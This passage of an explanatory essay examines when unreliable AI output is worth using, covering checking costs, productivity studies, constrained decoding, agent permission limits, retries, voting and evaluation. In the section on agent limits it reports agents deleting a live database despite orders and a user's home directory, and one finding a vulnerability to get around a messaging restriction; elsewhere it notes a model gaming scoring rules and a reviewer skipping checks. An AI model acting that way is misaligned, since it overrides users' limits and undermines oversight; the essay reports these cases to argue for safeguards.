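Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained one wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model does not describe this reviewer perfectly, since the reviewer usually checked everything or nothing instead of adjusting its effort. The experiment also does not show how people would behave.

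### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

Besides checking outputs, a designer has to decide whether the software should act at all. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a general rule for this and illustrated it with a program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar with an appointment filled in, ask first, or leave the user alone.

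The rule in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* starts from four outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. The designer scores each outcome from 0 to 1. Let B be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants the service. Let C be the harm from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected score when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when the probability p exceeds

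$$p^*=\frac{C}{B+C}$$

The option of asking first adds two more outcomes. Here is an example with made-up scores:

| | User wants the calendar | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Here B is 0.6 and C is 0.3, so if the software cannot ask the user, it should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above one in three. If it can ask, it should do nothing below 17%, ask between 17% and 67%, and open the calendar above 67%. An unwanted calendar window is a small nuisance that the user can close. If the software instead sent a reply accepting the meeting, an unwanted action might score 0, and the threshold for acting without asking would rise to 90%.

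The scores can change from moment to moment. Horvitz noted that an interruption does more harm to someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help them does more harm. He also advised designers to limit the harm done by wrong guesses. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. If it got the appointment wrong, the user was at least near the right page of the calendar.

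Unchecked outputs are a special case of this rule. If doing nothing is worth zero, an unchecked output is worth having when p is above L/(V + L), which is 33% for the shop's draft and 98% for its refund.

Applying the rule to each request separately requires a trustworthy probability for that request. LookOut made only one kind of prediction, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails. The Princeton tests showed that a language model's stated confidence is often a poor substitute for that kind of estimate. A shop that can't tell its doubtful refunds from its safe ones has to use the average success rate for all refunds, so its choice of which kinds of task to hand over matters a great deal.

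### Code suggestions, ideas, citations and medical notes

A task tolerates failure well if its output is quick to verify, which lowers c in the formula, and if the user can judge the result, which raises d. It also helps if mistakes are reversible and the stakes are low, since both reduce L, and if many different answers are acceptable, which raises p because the model has more ways to be right.

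| Task | Quick to verify | Reversible | Many acceptable answers | User able to judge | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Yes, for a line or two | Yes, until release | Several | Usually | Depends on the software |
| Brainstorming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Legal citations | Existence yes, relevance no | Not once filed | Few | Lawyers can | No |
| Medical summaries | No | Not once acted on | Several | Only with the full record | No |

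Brainstorming is well suited to unreliable models. Someone who wants a name for a shop can read twenty suggestions in a minute and needs only one good one, so the relevant measure is pass@k. Picking out the best outputs makes a demo misleading, but it is harmless here because the user does the picking and sees every failure. The main risk is limited. The twenty suggestions may all be variations on the same idea, and the user may never think of a better one.

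Code completion works well for short suggestions. The programmer can read a line in a few seconds, ignore it by typing on, and delete it later if it fails a test. These advantages shrink as the output grows. A change to thirty files takes a long time to read, and a programmer who didn't write it may not know what it was supposed to do. An error in a payment system can also cause losses long after the programmer has accepted the code.

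A model may be worth using for legal citations, despite the high stakes and few right answers, as long as somebody always checks that each case exists. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and that check catches practically every invented one, so in the formula c is tiny and dL is large. Confirming that a real case supports the argument takes much longer, because someone has to read it.

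Errors in medical summaries are harder to catch. Suppose a model condenses a patient's 200-page record into one page and leaves out an allergy. The doctor could catch the omission by reading the record, but the summary was supposed to save that reading. An invented statement at least appears on the page, where a link to the source would let the doctor check it quickly, but nothing on the page points to an omission. A summary that helps a doctor find things in the record is therefore safer than one that replaces it.

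The same problem affects any task where judging the output takes as much knowledge as producing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of statistical analysis, where checking that a method suits the data takes the same expertise as choosing the method. It also argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentrated effort than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic. That is probably true only of difficult code, since most programmers read routine code faster than they type it.

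### How much time checking takes

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how much time programmers spent checking suggestions from an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. They gave 21 programmers at a large company a coding task that took about 12 minutes on average. Each programmer then watched a recording of the session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion.

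The programmers spent 22.4% of the session checking Copilot's suggestions, more than they spent on any other activity, and 14% writing new functionality. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. Including the time spent waiting for suggestions and writing prompts, they spent just over half the session dealing with Copilot.

Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. Some accepted code to see it with syntax highlighting, or to find out where a series of suggestions was heading. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Software that records only the time between showing a suggestion and accepting it doesn't count this later work. Including it raised the average time for suggestions accepted before checking from about 3 seconds to 15.

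The researchers had no group working without Copilot, so they could not measure whether it slowed people down. Of the 21 participants, 17 thought it had made them faster. In a GitHub trial with 95 participants, those with Copilot wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. The task was unusually easy to verify because participants could see the automatic tests that their code had to pass.

The METR trial that measured a 19% slowdown used very different tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had developers supply 246 real tasks from projects they already worked on, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Before the trial, the developers forecast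 that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they mistakenly estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and writing prompts and waiting took additional time. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. That fits the formula, because getting and checking an output has to take less time than doing the work by hand, and experts work quickly on familiar code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

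The 19% is an average with a wide margin, from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. That range is wide because the developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way.

METR's (2026) follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers held back tasks that they expected AI to shorten a lot. Some developers also refused to take part, and others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

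Reviewing code now seems to be the bottleneck, whatever the true speed-up from agents is. In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. Of the respondents, 55% found large changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code.

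Review limits the gain in other professions too. *GDPval* (2025), which presents a test that OpenAI built from professional tasks, estimates how much time experts save if they review a model's draft and redo the work when the draft is not good enough. It reports that the savings shrink once reviewing and redoing are counted. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 to review a draft, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would work at most about 3.6 times as fast (404/113.5), as Lijo points out. An expert who accepts only the 39% of drafts that graders preferred to an expert's work, and redoes the rest, works just 12% faster. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but better drafts from a newer one can't raise the upper limit unless reviewing also becomes quicker.

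### Errors that someone else corrects

A worker who skips the check can save a lot of time but leave a colleague with extra work. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 US office workers about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't good enough to use. Fortune reported that 40% had received some in the previous month. According to BetterUp, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each piece, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. These are the recipients' own estimates, and annoyed recipients may overstate the time.

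Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports on a larger survey, conducted in November 2025, of 3,200 people at large companies. They estimated how much time AI saved them and how much they spent fixing poor AI output that others had sent them. The time spent on fixes came to about 37% of the time saved. By this measure AI still saved time overall, but the figure leaves out the time people spent correcting their own AI drafts.

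Workday also compared departments. Human resources staff made up 38% of the employees with the heaviest rework, the largest share of any group, while IT staff were more likely to see a net gain from AI. Workday attributes this to IT staff often using AI for exploratory work, where an imperfect answer is acceptable and easy to refine, while personnel decisions and compliance documents have to be right. This explanation fits the formula, but the survey did not test it. Workday also sells personnel software and recommends more spending on staff training.

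Records of actual work show a similar pattern in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. By May 2026 the data covered 22,000 developers. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The data have no comparison group, so they cannot show that AI caused all of this.

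Average completion times can hide the effect of errors if companies time only the first draft. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI shortens drafting but some errors survive review and cause extra work later. It recommends that studies report the full distribution of completion times, including later corrections, because a few very long repairs can cancel many small time savings. Even careful workers may misjudge the net benefit. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates.

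Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct. The limit is much lower in an experiment with management consultants, for which the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took about 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 took about 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received advice on prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The tool was worth using only if a client could discover and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes, which is unlikely.

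### Are the easy tasks worth doing?

Tasks in which mistakes do little harm may also have little value. The two often rise together, because a wrong decision does more harm when the decision is important. If a right answer is worth only 1, even a perfect model produces less value per answer than the shop gets from a carefully checked refund.

Church and Hovy expected people to accuse them of choosing easy problems to make bad software look good. They replied that an easy application is legitimate if it has real value, and gave Meteo as their example. For contrast, they cited a 1954 demonstration at Georgetown University, in which a computer translated a small text prepared in advance. The demonstration impressed the public and led people to expect far too much. Ten years later a government committee compared that translation with the output of newer systems on ordinary scientific text, found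 the older translation more readable, and concluded that there had been little progress.

I think their reply is right as far as it goes. Scientists at Oak Ridge valued their rough translations highly, since the alternative was often a long wait. A garbled sentence still did little harm, however important the subject, because the scientists were only deciding what to read. High volume can also make up for low value per use, as it did with weather forecasts. But the two researchers admitted that subjects as convenient as the weather are rare, and errors in many of the most valuable jobs, such as diagnosing illness, will always be serious.

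Product teams can sometimes change such a job so that the model does only the part that is easy to check. The refund assistant could find the order, quote the relevant line of the policy and propose an amount, leaving the clerk to compare the three and issue the refund. Suppose this halves the cost of a check to 1 and lets the clerk catch 98% of errors. If the model is still wrong one time in ten, a refund is worth 7, compared with 4 when done by hand. If the clerk comes to trust the assistant and skips half the checks, the refund is worth −17.

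## Limiting what the model may do and checking it by machine

The redesigned refund assistant leaves the payment to a clerk and does only work that the clerk can check quickly. Most teams with agents in real use have made a similar trade-off. Pan and colleagues studied such teams between April and November 2025 through 20 interviews and an online survey that covered 86 systems in production or pilots.

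Of the surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use structured workflows, in which developers fix the steps in advance and the model carries out each one. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only in a sealed-off test environment. To judge output, 74% of the surveyed systems rely on people, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules; some use more than one method. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have no formal benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known right answers.

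Every question was optional, so these percentages are based on fewer than the total of 86 replies. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about evaluation. Pan and colleagues found respondents at agent-building events and through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study leaves out projects that never reached a pilot, so it can't show whether failed projects used the same controls. The researchers treat the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem and warn against reading them as fixed rates.

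Newer figures suggest that agents have gained more access since then. In May and June 2026, Notion, Amplify and Vercel surveyed 1,053 people who build with AI. Among those using agents, the share whose agents could write data had risen from 52% to 90% in a year. This 90% was made up of 65% who allowed writing with human involvement and 25% who gave their agents full autonomy. The remaining 10% allowed only reading. The respondents were enthusiasts, and the largest group, at 23%, was founders and chief technology officers, so their answers probably describe early adopters better than the typical company.

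### Forcing the output into a fixed format

Software must be able to read a model's reply before acting on it, so the shop's payment system needs to find the assistant's decision in a predictable place. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text format that labels each value, and write a schema that lists the permitted labels and values. The shop's schema might allow only two replies, {"decision": "approve"} and {"decision": "refuse"}. Without further help, a model may write "Sure! I'd approve this one", which the payment system can't read.

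Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the format. The model computes its probabilities as usual. Before drawing a token, the software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add to one again:

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the format allows token $i$ at this point and 0 if it doesn't.

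Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% as the first token, "The" 10% and the opening brace 30%. A valid reply must begin with the brace, so the software raises its probability to 100%. The schema then allows only one continuation until the value, where the model might give "approve" 45%, "refuse" 30% and "perhaps" 25%. The software blocks "perhaps" and divides the other two by their total, 0.75, so "approve" gets 60% and "refuse" 40%. After either word the schema allows only the closing quotation mark and brace, so every reply is valid JSON.

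The software has to know which tokens the format allows, and checking a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at every step is slow. Willard and Louf (2023) avoid this in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* by turning the format into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. They work out in advance which tokens each state allows, so the software only has to look up a list during generation. In their example, the format is a decimal number and the whole vocabulary is "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is forbidden. If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed next.

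The method guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model, what year Noam Chomsky was born. With no limits on its output, it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When they allowed only a year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

A fixed format can also hide doubt. In the refund example, "perhaps" was the only sign that the answer was uncertain, and the software deleted it. The payment system receives the same "approve" whether or not the answer was certain. The shop should therefore add a value such as "refer to staff" to the schema, so that the model can give a valid answer without deciding on the refund.

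### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict output formats can make models reason less accurately. The open model Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of school maths problems in plain text but only 49% when the prompt asked for JSON in a specified layout. Strict formats did better on classification, where the model only has to pick from a list. Part of the loss in accuracy came from models answering before they had worked through the problem. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to join the last letters of four names in JSON mode, every reply gave the answer before the reasons.

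Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With a prompt that showed the format, enforcing the format raised Llama 3 8B's score on the letter task from 73% to 77%. The gain is about six of the 150 questions, and Kurt's employer, .txt, sells software for constrained decoding, but his point about the prompts was a good one.

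Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving six open models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it accounted for 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and reformatted its answer in a second pass. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths problems when the software enforced XML, an alternative to JSON.

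Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement alone does no harm. Take the reasoning as fixed, and suppose that the right answer fits the format. At each step, add up the probabilities of the allowed tokens, and let Z be the product of these sums along the path to the right answer. Then

$$P_{\text{constrained}}(\text{right}) = \frac{P(\text{right})}{Z} \;\geq\; P(\text{right})$$

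because Z is never more than 1. In the refund example, Z is 0.30 × 0.75, or 0.225. If "approve" is right, the unconstrained model produces that exact reply 13.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.45), and dividing by 0.225 gives 60%. Nguyen and colleagues count replies that the software can't read as wrong, which is how a company's payment system would treat them. In tests on eleven open models with matched prompts, constrained decoding consistently did as well as free generation or better. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer to a four-letter question.

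*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, turned written requests into calendar bookings. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48% when the software enforced the schema, although every reply was valid in both conditions. Almost all the failures were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid 180-minute booking, which a calendar program would have accepted. The proof concerns one exact text, so it doesn't rule out this result. Decoding software often accepts fields in only one order, for instance, and may block correct answers that a later check would have passed.

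The practical advice is less disputed than the theory. A developer should let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the proof, describes a way to do this in a single pass, which Nguyen and colleagues found used fewer than 15 extra tokens. Delaying the constraint may also preserve variety in the answers. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), merely asking for structured output changes which answer a model picks when several are acceptable. A team using a small model should also compare its accuracy with the constraint on and off, because accuracy can fall even when every reply is valid.

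### Limits on what an agent can do

Constrained decoding can keep the assistant's decisions in a readable format, but the assistant can still approve the wrong refund. Teams limit the damage from such errors by restricting what the assistant's output can affect.

| Limit | How the shop might use it | Failure it contains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant looks up orders but can't change them | Wrong changes to records | Wrong advice |
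| Sandbox (a sealed-off copy of a system) | A coding agent tests changes on the copy | Damage to the live system | Faults that appear only with live data |
| Narrow interface | The assistant can call one "refund this order" function and can't touch the payments database | Actions that nobody planned for | A refund on the wrong order |
| The user's own permissions | The assistant sees only the orders of the customer who has signed in | Leaks of other people's data | Mistakes with that customer's orders |
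| Spending cap | At most $50 a refund and $500 a day | Large or runaway losses | Small errors below the cap |
| Staged release | 1% of customers get a new version first | Common faults reaching everyone at once | Rare faults |
| Undo | Payments wait an hour before leaving | Errors that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody notices |

Pan and colleagues found most of these limits in use. One company's agent investigates software incidents and writes bug reports, but it can't change the live systems, and an engineer reads each report. The company also built a layer of functions that hides the details of its production systems from the agent. Three other teams let their agents write into a sandbox, where rule-based checks run before any change goes live. Another company's agent has the same access rights as the person using it.

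Narrow interfaces also make an agent easier to supervise. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a call to a well-defined function specifies the operation and its inputs, so the receiving service can identify the caller, reject invalid inputs and keep a record. An agent that clicks through a website is much harder to check. Zhu and Cai argue that a narrow coding agent with tests may be easier to verify than a stronger model operating an account through the screen. Working through the screen also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message the agent reads. If a customer tries this on the shop's assistant, the customer's own permissions limit what the attack can reveal.

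Written instructions are a poor substitute for any of these limits. An agent deleted the Replit customer's live database despite orders to leave it alone. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, heard similar stories from 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering. In one, an agent launched several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for the text they had to keep track of, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In another, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Software limits therefore need testing too. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, about 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits in software below the level of the prompt. Some builders skip these limits anyway because they slow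 the agent down.

A spending cap fixes the size of the worst loss, the number the shop found hardest to estimate. With a cap of $500 a day, a faulty assistant can't pay out more than that before the next morning. The cap doesn't cover other harm, such as an insulting reply or a promise that a customer later enforces.

Staged release catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a day and a new version mishandles 5% of them. If 1% of customers get the new version, it handles about 70 requests in the first week. The chance that it mishandles at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%, and three or four customers get a bad reply, compared with about 350 in a full release. Somebody still has to notice the bad replies, and a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would almost certainly go unseen at this stage.

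Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, such as making a bank transfer or sending an email. Engineers can delay such actions to allow time to cancel them, as email programs do when they hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send".

### Machine checks

Ordinary software can catch many wrong outputs. The shop can write rules that reject a refund if it exceeds the price paid, the order belongs to someone else, or the purchase was made more than thirty days ago. These rules always give the same result for the same input and use almost no computing power. Their main weakness is that they catch only errors the shop can specify in advance.

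Tests go further by running the output. A coding agent can compile its changes, run the project's tests and get the results within minutes. Pan and colleagues describe coding as rare in this respect. The builders of the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval comes late or the company loses money.

Tests can mislead as well. People interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described teams that judged agents by whatever tests already existed, including outdated ones that rejected a better solution. One interviewee had seen a model score highly but produce terrible results because it had learned the scoring rules. Most tests also don't measure whether code is easy to maintain.

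Software can also compare an output with its source. If the assistant must quote the line of the policy that it relies on, a text search will expose an invented rule, but it can't show that a genuine rule applies to this customer.

A model judge can check qualities that rules can't express, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question, but it makes mistakes too. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, out of 1,000 replies the judge rejects 45 bad ones and 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are false alarms. That share grows as the assistant improves. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may also miss the errors the assistant makes most confidently. Every team Pan and colleagues interviewed that uses a model judge also has people review some of the output. The teams in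 Lyu and colleagues' study used model judges only where software checks weren't possible.

### Retrying what a check rejects

Once a check rejects an output, the software can ask the model to try again. The gain can be large. Suppose that each step is right with probability p = 0.95 and that a check catches a share d = 0.9 of the errors. Out of 1,000 first attempts, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The check catches 45 of the wrong ones and sends those steps back, leaving 955 accepted outputs, of which 5 are wrong. Each retry has the same odds as a first attempt, so the error rate among all accepted steps is

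$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{1-(1-p)d}=\frac{0.005}{0.955}\approx 0.5\%$$

The chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises from 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, to 0.90. Each step takes 1.05 attempts on average, so retries add about 5% more model calls, and the checks take additional computation.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, that the check never rejects a correct output, that the software can retry as often as necessary, and that nothing irreversible happens before the check. If the check rejects 5% of correct outputs, the error rate barely changes, but the software has to repeat about 9% of attempts instead of 4.5%.

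Errors that recur do more damage. Suppose half of the errors come from steps that the model gets wrong every time, perhaps because the customer's record is ambiguous. Each retry on such a step gives another wrong answer a chance to pass the check. With unlimited retries one eventually will, and the chance of completing 20 steps correctly is only about 0.57. If the software passes the step to a person after three rejected attempts, a wrong output gets through on about 27% of these steps (1 − 0.9³) instead of all of them.

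A retry can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the payment system pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the assistant will record a failure and may pay again. Engineers attach a unique number to each payment so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number.

Retries are less useful for format errors. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, about Kurt's employer, points out that checking and regenerating multiplies costs, adds seconds or minutes of delay, and may never succeed. Constrained decoding avoids that loop but can't prevent content errors, so developers still need checks and retries for those.

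### Voting on small steps

When no check exists, the software can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.99% of moves right would almost certainly fail.

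The researchers had each model call decide a single move, giving it the current position and instructions for choosing the next move so that it didn't have to read a long history. For each move, the software kept asking until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out overlong or badly formatted replies, which the researchers took as signs that the model had gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model, and a lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

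Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The chance that the right answer wins is then

$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At p = 0.99, a lead of three leaves an error about once in a million moves, which gives the whole puzzle a 34% chance of success. A lead of four raises the chance to about 99% and needs only about four votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting remains practical even on very long tasks.

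The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each move has one right answer, two replies are easy to compare, and the researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model could carry out a known plan without mistakes. Much real work lacks these features. When a customer writes "end my plan and get last month back", "last month" could mean the previous calendar month or the past thirty days. Voting picks the model's most frequent reading, which may not be what the customer meant. If the output is a letter, no two samples will match word for word, and the software needs another model to decide which ones agree.

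Voting also makes results worse on steps where the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right result to 23%, and a lead of six reduces it to 8%. Such steps are common. No number of votes would produce right answers to the questions that models failed on all six runs in Kelly and colleagues' test. Mixing models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of systems that combine several agents.

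### Evaluation sets and upgrades that break products

A team can measure figures like the 95% success rate and 90% catch rate above with an evaluation set, a collection of inputs with expected results. The team runs it after every change to see whether the product improved.

Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built a test set. One of the five had experts write the answers from scratch, and the others drew on logs, support tickets and existing tests. Teams typically began with a small set of questions and approved answers, then added real user requests after an expert had reviewed them. In regulated fields, where little is public, collecting and labelling data took months. The other 15 teams compared versions on live users, asked for feedback and monitored the product. Companies seem better at recording what agents do than at testing them. In LangChain's *State of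 Agent Engineering*, a survey by a company that sells tools for both, 89% of organisations had some way to observe their agents, while 52% ran evaluations on test sets.

Scores on such a set are noisy. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees ran the same model with the same surrounding software twice and got different scores, which made it hard to tell whether a lower score was due to chance or to a harmful change. Suppose the shop tests two equally good versions of its assistant on 200 requests each, and both are right 90% of the time in the long run. Their scores will typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance. The shop would learn more by running both versions several times on the same requests and examining those where their results differ.

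That comparison matters most when the model changes, because a higher total can hide new failures. If the old model got 180 of the 200 requests right and the new one gets 184, the new model may have fixed 14 failures and caused 10 others, which could include the shop's most common question.

An upgrade can break a product whose prompts fit the old model too closely. Suppose the old model often skipped the policy, so a developer sensibly added an emphatic instruction to check it before every reply. A newer model might obey that instruction literally and look up the policy before answering "thank you". This can happen without any decision by the team, because a provider can update a model while the team's code and prompts stay the same. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". Pan and colleagues found that upgrades also discouraged teams from tuning a model's weights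 on their own data, since they would have to repeat the work for each new version. Fourteen of the 20 teams in their study used models as supplied.

Few companies can measure the effect of a model upgrade well. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. They found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product, about 26% had no explicit criteria for judging it, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Published benchmarks aren't enough to judge an upgrade either, because results also depend on the surrounding software. On 94 tasks drawn from seven companies, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 inside Anthropic's tool Claude Code and 53.5 inside OpenAI's Codex.

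A team can reduce the risk by requesting a fixed version of a model where the provider offers one, running its evaluation set on a new version before switching, and releasing that version to a small share of users first. The evaluation set also needs maintenance. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that public benchmarks lose their value within about three months because developers optimise for them, and several teams keep private sets that they continue to change. Adding every failure that a customer reports takes little effort and helps keep the set close to real use.

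### Do these limits waste what models can do?

An agent that must follow a fixed route and stop after ten steps will do less than the same model could without those limits. Critics can fairly say that a company pays for a powerful model and then uses only a fraction of its abilities.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed knew this and accepted it. They wanted to predict and control what the agent did, and they found that errors became more frequent as tasks grew more complex. Many had no quick way to check whether a result was right, so a longer run would have meant more unchecked work. They also had little to gain from more autonomy. Agents that took minutes to respond were still about ten times as fast as the people who previously did the work, and 15 of the 20 teams could let them run in the background. Many teams released their agents to employees first because mistakes did less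 harm there and experts were nearby.

The critics are right that some restrictions hold models back. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described rules and fallbacks that had compensated for a weak model and then limited its stronger successor. One interviewee compared them to shackles. Lorica reports a similar warning from Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft that over-scripted workflows stop agents from handling situations developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive issues such as fraud and safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step an agent takes on other issues.

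Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority without necessarily limiting how it reasons. Limits on reasoning are also more likely to become unnecessary as models improve. A better model may no longer need a script telling it to search by product name when a search by brand finds nothing, but it still has no reason to see another customer's orders, and the shop loses nothing by keeping that restriction.

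Limits on authority can also loosen if the evidence supports it. Zhu and Cai propose widening what an agent may do only when its builders can show that they will detect failures and recover from them. The shop could apply this to its spending cap by raising it to $200 after 299 ordinary refunds under $50 without a mistake, enough to support a 99% success rate at 95% confidence. Larger refunds may involve harder cases, so a clerk should keep checking them until the assistant has a record on those too.

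## Sending doubtful cases to people

Having a clerk check every refund limits how much time the assistant can save, so the shop would rather the clerk check only the refunds most likely to be wrong. In selective automation, a system scores its own confidence in each finished case, acts on the cases that score above a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The share of cases it handles alone is called its autonomous coverage.

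If c is the coverage, a is the accuracy on the cases the system accepts, and h is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases it passes on, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Suppose the assistant settles 70% of requests and gets 84% of those right, while the clerk gets 90% of the others right. Overall accuracy is then 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.90, or about 86%.

Suppose the assistant would be right 72.5% of the time if it handled all 1,000 requests. If the shop picked the clerk's 300 requests at random, the assistant would get only about 508 of its 700 right, for a total of 778. Using the confidence scores to pick them, as in the arrangement above, raises the total to 858. If the scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, all 700 accepted answers would be right and the total would be 970. The scores don't have to be well calibrated to pick the clerk's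 requests, since a threshold uses only their order.

### Sixteen systems and 750 clinical audits

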